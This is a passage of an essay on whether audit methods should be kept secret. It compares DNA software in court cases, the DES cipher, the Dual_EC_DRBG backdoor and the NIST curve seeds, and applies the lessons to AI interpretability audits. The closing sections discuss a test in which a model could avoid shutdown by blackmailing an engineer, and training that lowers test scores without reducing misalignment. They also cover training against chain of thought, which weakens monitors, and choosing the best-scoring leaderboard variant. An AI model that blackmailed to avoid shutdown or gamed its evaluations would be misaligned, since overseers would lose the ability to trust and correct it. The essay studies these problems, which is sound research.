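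Bove counted this silence against the defence. It is some evidence that the experts had found nothing serious, because Anderson's lawyers had a strong reason to use any fault that would help. But an expert under a protective order cannot disclose a fault without a court's permission, and this expert had not received all the access requested. The silence is therefore less informative than a published report of a completed review would be, even one that found no errors. In the FST case, too, a protective order kept the details of Adams's critique from other defendants until ProPublica persuaded the judge to lift it.

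The Third Circuit held in March 2026 that prosecutors could use TrueAllele evidence without releasing the code. Anderson's defence had received the algorithm, a computer running TrueAllele, the DNA data, about 27,000 other profiles to test, records of the company's own testing and a log of changes to the code. Bove reasoned that the code merely puts the algorithm into a programming language, and that the defence could have run tests to look for wrong answers. The first point did not hold for FST, whose code departed from its published description. TrueAllele's change log partly addresses this concern if the developer recorded every change that mattered.

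The two appeals courts also disagreed about whose acceptance counts. The New Jersey judges included computer scientists among the relevant experts because TrueAllele's results depend on software. Bove limited the group to specialists in forensic DNA identification and warned that a broader rule would have no obvious limit, since most sciences use software. A narrower group makes general acceptance easier to show, but DNA specialists may lack the training to judge whether a program is well built.

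### Fourteen errors in STRmix

The developers of STRmix have published a list of its coding errors, a rare record of how people find faults in such a program. The STRmix team (2021) responded to the Pickett ruling by explaining how each of 14 errors in released versions was found.

| How the error came to light | Found by users | Found by the STRmix team |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual results during use | 2 | 1 |
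| Parallel calculation of intermediate results | 3 | 8 |

In a parallel calculation, a checker works out the program's intermediate steps separately and compares the results with the program's. This is stricter than checking whether the final ratio falls on the correct side of 1, because an error in one step may barely change that ratio. The checker must know the method in detail and see the program's intermediate numbers, but does not need to read the code.

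Independent experts had inspected the code three times by then and found none of the errors, though some were already present. This undermines the claim in several briefs to the Pickett court that code review had exposed STRmix's faults. But three inspections are too few to show that code review cannot work, and reviewers' success depends on their time and tools. The list also cannot include errors that nobody has found. The STRmix team found nine of the 14 errors, but it had unlimited access to its own code and knew the method thoroughly, so its success is weak evidence about what outsiders could achieve without the code.

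The critics' main example was an error in Queensland, which they said had affected 60 criminal cases. According to the STRmix team, laboratory analysts found the error while using the software, and the laboratory reissued 24 statements before the cases came to court. The changes were minor. Some of the reissued likelihood ratios were identical to the originals because Australian laboratories report no ratio above 100 billion. When the developers reviewed more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand, they found the error in 22. They say that none of the 14 errors affected a conviction.

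These figures come from the developers, who have an interest in the program's reputation, but they are more informative than a general assurance because they include the number of cases checked. Even so, the error had been in the program since 2012 and became public in 2015. Adams and Matthews add that developers of DNA software sometimes disclose defects years after discovering them and do not always recalculate the affected results.

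Adams had also reviewed STRmix's code under a protective order. A court in Washington State wrote that Adams had found problems that "negatively affected the functioning of the software", and the Pickett judges repeated this. The STRmix team points out that the phrase does not appear in Adams's testimony. Adams had said only that the code revealed information that was important for understanding the program and unavailable from any other source. Adams could not disclose it publicly, so readers cannot tell whether it concerned faults or merely details of the design.

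Much less is public about errors in TrueAllele. In a Nebraska case, Cybergenetics disclosed a 46-page log of changes to the part of the program that calculates and displays likelihood ratios. Adams searched it and found the word "bug" 101 times. This count doesn't show how many separate errors there were, and Adams did not think all of the bugs were serious. But the log did not formally explain how the developers found or removed the bugs.

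### State v. Caneiro

New Jersey examined STRmix at length in the case of Paul Caneiro, whom prosecutors charged with murdering four people in Colts Neck in 2018. A private laboratory, Bode Technology, had used version 2.5.11 on evidence from the case. In 2024 the state's Supreme Court sent the dispute back so that the hearing would also cover version 2.8.0. The judge therefore considered both versions that had produced evidence. In New York, by contrast, the commission had approved one version of FST and the laboratory had used another.

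New Jersey had also changed its legal test since Pickett. General acceptance was now only one of four factors, alongside the adequacy of standards, publication and peer review, and testability and error rates. Lemieux (2025), in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, heard twelve days of testimony and argument and considered more than 180 exhibits. Seven experts testified for the State and five for the defence, including Adams and Heimdahl. The State's experts were developers and early supporters of STRmix, or forensic scientists who used it daily. One of the developers, John Buckleton, had also defended FST's removal function in print.

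In March 2025 Lemieux ruled that the jury could hear the STRmix evidence. The judge found the program reliable in its basic method, in both laboratories' setup and in its application to the case. In the judge's view, STRmix could handle all the samples, though some might deserve vigorous cross-examination.

Lemieux was unimpressed by the computer scientists' demand for a comprehensive code review, which they called essential but none of them had completed for the hearing. In the judge's words, they had viewed the supporting documents, "called it lacking, and gone no further". This criticism is stronger for STRmix than it would be for TrueAllele in Pickett, because STRmix's developers offer defence teams access to the code under a non-disclosure agreement. A court learns little from experts' warning that a fault may exist if they had a reasonable opportunity to look for one and did not take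 it.

The defence argued that limits on the review had prevented a proper examination. If so, the lack of a completed review reflects the terms of access more than the code. Either way, an unfinished review is not evidence that the code is correct, and Lemieux did not treat it as such. The judge stated that the State still had to prove reliability even if the defence had failed to disprove it.

The defence also complained of missing error rates and pointed to gaps in the laboratories' own tests. One laboratory's validation included only two samples at the lowest contribution it tested, meaning the smallest share of the DNA that came from one person. Small shares are the hardest to interpret because a contributor's variants are more likely to go undetected. A program that gave misleading results on half of such samples would still get both right one time in four. Even if the program got both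 right, the laboratory could rule out only failure rates above about 78% with 95% confidence. The laboratory might have had other grounds for trusting the program at that level, such as published studies from elsewhere, but two samples were too few to establish an error rate.

### What a test on known samples can show

Output tests can measure how often a program errs on samples like those tested. In one study of STRmix that courts have cited, the program correctly excluded 99.1% of 300,000 people who were known not to be in a mixture. For TrueAllele, the main evidence in *United States v. Anderson* was a 2014 study that Perlin conducted with Virginia's forensic science department. According to the trial judge (Brann, 2023), the researchers took 100 genotypes that TrueAllele had inferred from evidence and compared each with 10,000 random profiles, for a total of a million comparisons. The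 appeals court gives the rate of false inclusions as 0.005%.

Brann distinguished this result from another figure that Perlin had called an error rate. Perlin said that someone who had not touched Anderson's gun had a one in 146 trillion chance of getting such a high ratio. TrueAllele had calculated that figure itself for this one case. If its analysis of the mixture were wrong, the figure could be wrong for the same reason, so it isn't an independent check.

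Even a real test against random people establishes less than its size suggests. For a given mixture *E*, let *g* stand for a DNA profile and P(*g*) for the share of people who have it. The average likelihood ratio over random people is

Σ P(*g*) × P(*E* | *g*) / P(*E* | *H*d) = 1

because P(*E* | *H*d), the probability of the mixture if a random person contributed, is itself the sum of P(*g*) × P(*E* | *g*) over all profiles. If the average is 1, no more than one random person in 1,000 can have a ratio of 1,000 or higher. This remains true when the program misreads the mixture, since the same wrong probabilities appear above and below the line.

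A low rate of false inclusions shows that a program handles population frequencies sensibly, but testers also need mixtures with known contributors to find out whether it interprets mixtures correctly. Suppose a program wrongly attributes every mixture to a profile that one person in a million has, giving that profile a likelihood ratio of a million and every other profile a ratio of zero. A test with a million random people would find only about one false inclusion, but the program would exclude nearly every true contributor. The Virginia study used evidence from real criminal cases, in which nobody knows for certain who contributed. Four of the seven peer-reviewed studies before the Pickett court used mixtures made in a laboratory, so they can test whether the program interprets those kinds of mixture correctly.

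A large number of comparisons can also make a test seem to have exercised more of the program than it did. TrueAllele first infers genotypes from a mixture and then compares them with people's profiles. The million comparisons in the Virginia study reused 100 inferred genotypes, so an error that depends on an unusual feature of a mixture had at most 100 chances to occur.

Software often contains branches, instructions that run only under particular conditions. If a faulty branch runs in a share *q* of cases, the chance that *n* independent test samples trigger it at least once is

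1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The STRmix error occurred in 22 of about 20,000 cases, so *q* is about 0.0011. A test with 100 mixtures would have about a 10% chance of triggering such an error, and a test with 439 mixtures, the number in FST's validation study, would have about a 38% chance. Testers would need about 2,700 mixtures for a 95% chance. They would also have to notice the error, which is easy to miss when it only slightly changes a ratio with no known true value. FST's function ran far more often, but testers who looked only at the overall rate of false inclusions would have missed it too.

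The best argument for code review is that a reviewer can see a rare branch in the code without having to trigger it, though reviewers can also overlook errors, as STRmix's history shows. Planted faults test an interpretability audit much as known mixtures test DNA software, and they too may never use the part of the method that fails on a different kind of fault.

The problem of untested versions arose with TrueAllele, as it had with FST. Upturn, a nonprofit that studies how institutions use technology, told the Pickett court that the version of TrueAllele in that case was newer than every validation study the State had cited. A laboratory could deal with this by repeating enough of the tests after each change, without showing anyone the code.

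Checking whether a test covers the conditions of a particular case requires data that the developer or laboratory may not have published. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviewed the field in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, which it published as a draft in 2021 and finalised in December 2024. When NIST announced the draft, it said that too little data was public for anyone to assess the reliability of these methods independently. According to Bove's comparison of the two versions, the final one omits a concern about the lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA, but still says that there is not enough public data for an "external and independent assessment". The Third Circuit held that courts do not have to wait for such an assessment before admitting evidence. A scientist who wants to know the error rate on a particular kind of mixture still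 needs the missing data, which access to the source code would not supply.

Cybergenetics has since made some concessions to its critics. Its *TrueAllele Transparency* lists validation data, error-rate methods, working software and source code among the company's disclosures to opposing experts. Such disclosure is not publication, and the value of the code access will depend on whether experts may run the code, use their own tools and report what they find.

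In Anderson's case, Cybergenetics also ran a check that did not require TrueAllele's code. It analysed the same DNA data with five programs from unaffiliated developers, and all five gave ratios similar to TrueAllele's. Separate teams are unlikely to make the same programming mistake, so the agreement is good evidence against a large coding error in that result. The check also covered the version and the mixture that mattered in the case, which a general validation study may not. However, it would not expose a wrong assumption shared by all the programs, such as an incorrect number of contributors. Unlike the five programs, Anthropic's interpretability tools sometimes gave conflicting results about Claude Mythos Preview.

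## The secret design rules of the DES cipher

The developers of the DNA programs described their methods publicly but withheld their code. IBM and the US government did the reverse with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the government adopted in 1977. The complete algorithm was public and anyone could program it, but for almost twenty years its designers did not explain how they had chosen the tables at its centre. Some people suspected that the tables hid a weakness, but the tables turned out to protect against an attack that nobody had published when DES was designed.

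### A public cipher with unexplained tables

DES began when a banking customer asked IBM to protect the messages between cash machines and a central computer. Without protection, a thief could copy a message authorising a payout and resend it to empty the machine. Coppersmith (1994), who helped design the cipher at IBM, gives an account of it in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

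The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wanted a cipher for sensitive but unclassified data. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a history of the project, the bureau required that security depend only on the secrecy of the key, because it would publish everything else. It received IBM's cipher after a second public call in 1974, published the specifications in March 1975 and held two workshops in 1976.

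DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. It splits the 64 bits into two halves and mixes them in 16 rounds, each of which makes a new half from the previous two:

*m*ᵢ₊₁ = *m*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *f*(*k*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ)

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The 48 bits of *k*ᵢ come from the key. The function *f* works in four steps:

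1. It divides the 32 bits of *m*ᵢ into eight overlapping groups of six, so that neighbouring groups share two bits.
2. It combines each group with six key bits by XOR.
3. It looks up each result in one of eight tables, called S-boxes, each of which returns four bits.
4. It rearranges the resulting 32 bits in a fixed order.

The S-boxes are the only part of DES that is not linear. Without them, every bit of the output would be an XOR of message bits and key bits, and an attacker could find the key by solving simultaneous equations. The cipher's strength therefore depends heavily on the S-boxes, which are eight tables of 64 entries each. There are 2^256 possible tables of this size, a number that Loebenberger and Nüsken's historical overview of the design rules compares to the number of particles in the observable universe. The standard listed the eight tables without explaining why they were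 chosen.

Outsiders could find some of the rules by studying the tables. For example, each row of every S-box contains each number from 0 to 15 exactly once. A random table would have this property less than once in 10^23 tries, so the designers must have intended it. In 1976 a group of researchers that included Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman worked out several of the rules this way. But they could not tell what each rule was for, or whether the designers had followed others that were harder to see.

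### The suspicions of the 1970s

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the US government, evaluated the cipher for the bureau and recommended changes. IBM altered the S-boxes. Walter Tuchman, the main designer of the final algorithm, said at one of the workshops that the change was partly to meet a security requirement he had not known about before. Some critics suspected that the NSA had weakened the S-boxes or built in a trap door that would let it read encrypted messages.

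The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated and concluded, in an unclassified summary published in 1978, that the NSA had not tampered with the design. It also found that the agency had indirectly helped with the S-boxes and had convinced IBM that a shorter key would be enough. Nothing revealed since contradicts these conclusions. But the committee's full study stayed classified and the design rules stayed secret, so sceptics in 1978 could not check the conclusions themselves and had only the word of the committee and the NSA.

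### Differential cryptanalysis

The attack that the designers had in mind is called differential cryptanalysis. Someone who tries to trace one message through DES soon gets stuck, because unknown key bits enter every S-box. Tracing the difference between two messages avoids this problem. If the six message bits entering an S-box are *a* in one message and *b* in the other, and *k* is the six key bits, then

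(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The key cancels out. The attacker knows how the two inputs to the S-box differ without knowing either input.

The table then turns an input difference into an output difference. For any nonzero input difference, the 64 possible inputs form 32 pairs. There are 16 possible output differences, so an even table would produce each of them for two pairs. Coppersmith gives a very uneven example from the first S-box. When the inputs differ by 110100, only eight of the 16 output differences can occur, and one of them, 0010, occurs for eight of the 32 pairs. An attacker who predicts 0010 will be right a quarter of the time, compared with a sixteenth for an even table.

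A correct prediction also reveals information about the key. Only eight pairs, or 16 inputs, turn an input difference of 110100 into an output difference of 0010. In the last round, the attacker can read from the encrypted text the message bits that were combined with six key bits to form the S-box input. Each of the 16 inputs therefore corresponds to one value of those key bits, which leaves 16 possible values out of 64. Further pairs of messages rule out more of these values.

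To use the last round like this, the attacker must first predict the differences through the earlier rounds. The attacker picks a likely pattern of differences and gets many pairs of messages with the right starting difference encrypted under the secret key, then looks for pairs whose encrypted versions fit the pattern. An S-box is active in a given round if its two inputs differ, and each active box adds a prediction that may fail. An inactive box receives identical inputs, so its outputs are certain to be identical too.

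### How the rules limited the attack

Coppersmith lists eight rules for the S-boxes and three for the rearrangement that follows them. The seventh S-box rule limits how predictable a single table can be: for any input difference other than zero, no more than eight of the 32 pairs may give the same output difference. The example above is exactly at this limit. Each active box therefore holds to the pattern with a probability of at most 1/4. If the boxes behave independently, which is a simplification, a pattern with *n* active boxes has a probability of at most

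(1/4)^*n*

Most of the other rules make *n* large. Suppose only one S-box is active in some round. Its inactive neighbours share its outer input bits, so its two inputs can differ only in the two middle bits. Two of the rules then require its outputs to differ in at least two bits. The rearrangement sends those bits to different S-boxes, and each bit makes a box active in either the round before or the round after. A pattern with exactly one active box in every round would need two boxes that feed each other's middle bits, which the third rearrangement rule forbids.

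By arguments of this kind, Coppersmith arrives at an average of at least 1.6 active boxes a round, with one exception. Over all 16 rounds this gives

*n* = 16 × 1.6 = 25.6 and (1/4)^25.6 = 2^−51.2

or about one chance in 2.6 quadrillion. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later found a way to avoid predicting some rounds at the beginning and end, so that the pattern had to hold for only 12. The limit then becomes

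*n* = 12 × 1.6 = 19.2 and (1/4)^19.2 = 2^−38.4

or about one chance in 360 billion.

The exception is a pattern with three neighbouring active boxes in every second round and none in between, an average of only 1.5. The seventh rule alone would have allowed each active round a probability of up to (1/4)^3, or 1/64. The designers therefore added an eighth rule, which required them to arrange the tables so that the best pattern of this kind was as unlikely as possible. They got it down to

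7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192

or about 1/234. Twelve rounds contain six active ones, so the whole pattern holds about once in 2^47.2 pairs. Biham and Shamir used this pattern, and their attack needed about 2^47.2 chosen messages. If the three boxes had only just met the seventh rule, the pattern could have been about 2,400 times more likely.

The 2^47.2 messages, about 160 trillion, would be very hard for an attacker to obtain. The attacker has to choose their contents, and the machine that holds the secret key has to encrypt them all. At a million messages a second, the encryption would take about five years. Trying all 2^56 keys takes more steps, but attackers can do them on their own computers.

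### What IBM withheld and what it cost

IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". After talks with the NSA, they kept the design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the technique. It worked against many ciphers, and revealing it would have reduced the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography.

Outsiders reached the same idea about 15 years later. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke a four-round version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, by comparing encryptions of related messages. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on DES shortened to eight rounds but didn't explain it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on FEAL, and Biham and Shamir's papers followed, including their 1992 attack on the full 16-round DES. Coppersmith disclosed the rules in 1994 and wrote that the secrecy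 had protected "hidden strengths of the algorithm, not hidden weaknesses".

Coppersmith had a personal interest in this conclusion and admits to strong opinions about DES, but anyone can test the printed tables against the rules, and Biham and Shamir independently measured how well DES resisted the attack. The claim that IBM knew of the attack by 1974 depends on the company's account, but it fits the tables, which already contained the defence when the bureau published them in 1975. NIST also concludes that the changes to the S-boxes made DES stronger.

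This is good evidence for withholding. DES users were protected by knowledge that attackers outside the intelligence agencies seem to have lacked. The private experts were far ahead of the public ones, and peer review in 1977 could not have improved their defence against this attack, because no outside reviewer is known to have understood it.

Much of the harm fell on people outside IBM and the NSA. NTT's engineers designed FEAL in the 1980s without knowing about an attack that IBM had guarded DES against a decade earlier. Murphy broke the four-round version with 20 chosen messages. A cipher that can be broken with so few messages offers almost no protection, though the number isn't directly comparable with the 2^47.2 for DES because each added round makes an attack much harder. The NSA may have regarded weak foreign ciphers as a benefit of secrecy, but they put the companies that used them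 at risk. Publishing the attack in the 1970s would have warned designers, but it would also have helped attackers break ciphers already in use.

The secrecy also caused suspicion, which spread to later standards. In the early 1990s NIST proposed a digital signature method that the NSA had developed. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) recounts that supporters of RSA, a competing method whose patent holders charged licence fees, claimed the NSA had put a back door in NIST's method. They had a commercial reason to say so, but the government was in a poor position to answer them because it had refused for years to explain its last standard, DES.

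Publishing the DES algorithm limited the damage from keeping its design rules secret, because cryptographers could still attack the cipher. By contrast, only a few invited reviewers could examine the NSA's later Skipjack cipher while it was classified. Few people outside military and intelligence organisations studied ciphers in the early 1970s, and NIST credits DES with training a generation of cryptographers. Attacks on DES became a standard research subject, and one of them exposed a gap in IBM's design rules.

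### Linear cryptanalysis and the missing rule

In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric developed linear cryptanalysis. The attacker looks for a set of message bits, encrypted bits and key bits whose XOR is 0 slightly more or less than half the time. If the share differs from one half by *ε*, the attacker needs roughly 1/*ε*² messages to detect the difference, so a difference of one in a thousand requires about a million messages. Each such set of bits reveals something about the key.

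Coppersmith estimated that the attack needed about 10^14 bytes of text, compared with 10^15 for differential cryptanalysis. The attacker also needed only to know the messages, not choose them. Coppersmith still thought the attack was much harder in practice than trying every key.

The second S-box rule gave some protection by requiring that no single output bit come close to matching an XOR of input bits. Coppersmith describes a stronger rule that would also have covered combinations of output bits, but says that "to the best of my recollection" the team did not use it. The fifth S-box has a bias that the second rule allows, because that rule considers output bits one at a time. The XOR of the S-box's four output bits equals the second input bit for only 12 of the 64 inputs, where an even split would give 32, so always predicting the opposite of the input bit is right 81% of the time.

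The designers had therefore guarded against tables that were close to linear, but the evidence suggests they did not foresee Matsui's attack. A team that knew about it would have had good reason to include the stronger rule. Coppersmith recommends the rule for future ciphers, along with larger S-boxes and more rounds. The team could not have used larger S-boxes in 1974, because it had already chosen the largest that would let DES fit on one chip. Coppersmith's account covers only IBM, and the NSA may have known more.

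Publishing the rules in 1977 might have exposed the gap sooner, since a careful reader could have asked why the second rule was limited to single bits. But both insiders and outsiders had difficulty seeing the importance of the missing rule without knowing the attack. Outsiders already had the tables, and Shamir pointed out the imbalance in the fifth S-box in 1985, yet Matsui did not turn such imbalances into an attack on the full cipher until eight years later.

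Outside cryptographers could build on the rules only after Coppersmith published them. Loebenberger and Nüsken trace the rules' development into simplified DES-like ciphers with improved properties, and analyse how the various rules affect resistance to both attacks.

IBM's private team had prepared very well for an attack it knew about, but less well for one it apparently did not know about. Similarly, an audit validated on planted faults may miss other kinds of faults.

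### A weakness outsiders could calculate

The 56-bit key length was public, and critics attacked it immediately. They only had to estimate how fast a machine could try keys, which required no knowledge of the S-boxes. In 1977 Diffie and Hellman described a machine that would test a trillion keys a second and get through all 2^56 in about 20 hours. They estimated it would cost around $20 million.

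The bureau replied that DES was adequate against any practical attack for its expected lifetime and promised a review every five years. The critics answered that some data would stay sensitive for longer than five years and that a widely used cipher would be hard to replace. The bureau's staff and Tuchman knew that applying DES three times could extend the effective key to 112 or 168 bits, but the bureau did not emphasise this.

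The critics were right about computing power. In 1997 a large network of computers found a DES key in about five months. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for about $130,000 that tested roughly 90 billion keys a second and needed 4.5 days on average to find the right one.

The public argument did not lead to a longer key in 1977, so openness did not guarantee that the government would act on good criticism. But it did let users judge the risk of a short key for themselves. A bank could estimate how long its data had to stay secret and how quickly computers were improving, and encrypt three times if it was worried, but it had no similar way to estimate the risk of a hidden trap door.

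A general opinion of the NSA was also a poor guide to the two decisions. The agency had supported strong S-boxes but argued for a key that proved too short, so anyone who judged both decisions by their trust or distrust of the agency would have been wrong about one of them.

### The backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG

In 2006 NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator whose output can serve as secret keys. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. A computer can easily add *P* to itself *s* times to get *sP*, but it cannot feasibly recover *s* from *P* and *sP* if the curve is large enough. The standard specified *P* and *Q* without showing how *Q* was chosen.

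The generator keeps a secret number *s*. At each step it outputs most of the first coordinate of *sQ*, and uses the first coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. From the output, that person can reconstruct *sQ* and calculate

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This gives the next secret number and therefore all later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits of the coordinate, but trying all 65,536 possibilities is easy.

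Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. The public design let them prove that a backdoor was possible, but they could not prove that anyone held *d*, because elliptic curves make it infeasible to calculate *d* from *P* and *Q*. NIST responded to press coverage by saying that there was no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

That was true of the public evidence until 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked classified documents to journalists. The *New York Times* reported that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Later reports revealed that the NSA had paid the company RSA Security $10 million to make the generator its default. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

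For six years, outsiders correctly suspected a backdoor but couldn't confirm it. Their suspicion was still more useful than the one about DES, because they could say exactly what the backdoor would be and who could use it. A cautious programmer could choose another generator.

### The seeds of the elliptic-curve standards

The exposure of Dual_EC_DRBG made people look again at another set of unexplained numbers from the NSA, the "seeds" that define a group of elliptic curves NIST published in 2000. These curves now protect much of the web. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) prints one of the seeds, a string of 40 hexadecimal digits.

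To make a curve, the designers put a seed through SHA-1, a hash function that scrambles its input and is hard to reverse, and used the result to set one of the curve's coefficients. Anyone could repeat this step. The NSA could not simply choose a coefficient and work back to a seed, but it could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only the agency knew about.

Most experts doubted this. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* (2023), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda repeated an argument from Koblitz and Menezes that a search through seeds succeeds only if weak curves are fairly common, and that some researcher outside the NSA would probably have found such a common weakness within 25 years. Valsorda also noted that anyone who discovered the weakness could exploit a weak curve, whereas the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG worked only for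 someone who held a secret number. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, also pointed out that the seeds were not the constants of the compromised generator.

Doubt persisted anyway. In *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, Cook (2026) cites the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor as a reason the doubt was understandable. The NSA had no documented explanation to offer. Jerry Solinas, the employee said to have generated the seeds, remembered hashing a joke like "Jerry deserves a raise", but had lost the exact wording. He tried similar phrases without success and died in 2023. Valsorda then offered $12,288 for the inputs that produced the seeds, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity.

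The search had started from a false memory. In October 2026, an internal Claude model at Anthropic found in under half an hour that the seeds had come from an ordinary random number generator in the C programming language. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that the model tested 34 combinations of generators typical of the 1990s. In several seeds, the top bits of each 32-bit block were always zero, a trace that one of these generators leaves. The model then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting value, the time on the computer's clock. The ten times it recovered fell between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a run that began on 16 August 1997.

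In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports writing a separate program that confirmed the result. The generator accepts about 2^32 starting values, and taking the first 4,000 or so candidates from each gives about 2^44 possible seeds. The probability that an unrelated 160-bit seed would match one of them by chance is about one in 2^116.

The result does not strictly rule out a search for weak curves, since someone could have tried many starting times. But a year has only about 32 million seconds, so a person who tried every one and took the first valid curve or two from each run could expect to find a weakness only if it affected at least one curve in tens of millions. This considerably strengthens Koblitz and Menezes's argument.

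The method yields about twice as many valid seeds as the standards contain. Valsorda found no good reason why the NSA had skipped the others, though skipping half of them would give a dishonest designer very little extra choice. According to Infobae, Anthropic could not account for the seed of one further curve, B-163, or for the starting points of four of the main curves. The starting points matter less because each of those four curves has a prime number of points, so an attacker who could solve the underlying problem for one starting point could solve it for any other.

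Robinson (2026), writing in *A Good Day for Cryptography* for the nonprofit that received the prize money, notes that the missing answer had eroded trust in encryption that much of the internet depends on. A few lines in a public file in 1997 would have prevented this. The false lead from Solinas also shows that secret work can become hard to verify even for the people who did it, which is a reason for caution about Coppersmith's account of DES, part of which depends on memories about twenty years old.

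### Why silence tells outsiders so little

Officials gave outsiders no adequate explanation in any of the three disputes, each time for a different reason.

| Unexplained choice | Reason for the silence | What it turned out to be | How outsiders learned this |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES S-boxes | To conceal an attack | A defence against that attack | Other researchers rediscovered the attack, and a designer then published the rules |
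| Points in Dual_EC_DRBG | To conceal a backdoor | A backdoor | Public analysis showed that it was possible, and leaked documents pointed to the NSA |
| Elliptic-curve seeds | Nobody had kept a record | Ordinary random numbers | An AI model reconstructed the procedure |

An agency that has strengthened a cipher against a secret attack will refuse to explain its design choices, and so will an agency that has planted a backdoor. If the refusal is about equally probable in both cases, it should not change anyone's opinion of the cipher. The agency's assurances are little better as evidence, since it would give them in both cases too.

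Cryptographers did better when they examined what was public. They could see from the published design of Dual_EC_DRBG that a chosen pair of points could act as a master key, and from the hash in the elliptic-curve standard that a similar trick would be far harder there. With DES, they could measure how well the tables resisted every attack they knew. All three disputes would have been harder to settle if the algorithms had been secret as well.

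NIST draws the general lesson that security by obscurity does not work, and cites secret ciphers in mobile phones and video disc players that were found to be insecure after leaks or reverse engineering. These examples are a biased sample because they include only ciphers that were exposed. The S-boxes also show that people working in secret can do excellent work. Still, the examples show that many companies trusted ciphers that outsiders then broke, sometimes within days, so the designers' confidence was poor evidence of quality.

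When NIST set out to replace DES in 1997, it asked for public submissions and received 21. Fifteen met its initial criteria, and in August 1999 it chose five for further analysis. NIST considered the process open enough to remove nearly all suspicion of secret trap doors.

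## Evidence that publishing a test can weaken it

Publishing an audit method may make it worse at finding faults, which is the main scientific argument for withholding it. A language model's developer keeps training the model, partly on text from the internet, and can adjust it until it passes a test. NIST did not face this problem when it asked the public to attack the candidates for replacing DES, because a cipher stays the same however many people study it.

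### The argument for withholding

Some advocates of withholding would keep interpretability tools from developers, not just the public. They compare an audit to a tripwire, which doesn't work on people who know where it is. They think current tools stop working under even slight training pressure, and that developers might train a model against a tool without noticing and sincerely believe the model is safe.

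Under one such proposal, trusted evaluators would buy new tools and use them only to test the most advanced models. They would tell a developer that its model had failed, but not what they had found. The developer would then have to make the model safer in general, because it would have no specific test to aim at. The evaluators would also learn how well their tools predict a model's behaviour, because nobody would have trained the model to satisfy those tools.

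This would require evaluators independent enough to announce that a leading company's model has failed. Evaluators currently work under voluntary agreements, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, so a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse to take part. The evaluators would also need access to the model's activations, which developers guard closely. Running a secret tool on the developer's own servers may reveal it to the developer.

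The UK AI Safety Institute, a government evaluator, also keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, but aims to publish some of its results, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). The institute states that its tests are not comprehensive and that it does not certify any system as safe. Readers who take that warning seriously will get less false assurance from a secret test.

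### Training against a test

Anthropic has found that training a model on situations like those in a test can reduce its misaligned behaviour on that test. Anthropic's agentic misalignment evaluation puts a model in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had Claude write tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in them. When the examples included ethical reasoning, the average rate of misaligned behaviour on three such evaluations fell from 22% to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger training set.

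Training on such dilemmas did not reduce misalignment on automated audits that the researchers had held out. The researchers consider this training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Anthropic had used it on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

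Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. With far less training data, it did as well on the original evaluations as the model trained on dilemmas similar to the tests, and it did better on a broader assessment. Two models could therefore score almost the same on the blackmail-type tests although one was better aligned in general. For the model trained on similar dilemmas, the score was a less reliable guide to general alignment.

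Secrecy from the public would not have prevented this, because Anthropic had designed both the evaluation and the training. Measurements that the company had kept out of training exposed the problem, and they would have done so whether or not outsiders knew about them.

Companies can also train against a signal by accident. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research warns that training against a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) or against interpretability tools sacrifices much of their value for monitoring. It adds that developers can do this unintentionally in many ways. A company could therefore weaken an audit method even while keeping it secret from the public.

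### Selecting a model that passes

A developer can also weaken a test without training on it, by testing many models and releasing the one that does best. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, and that the site let some companies withhold the scores of variants they did not release.

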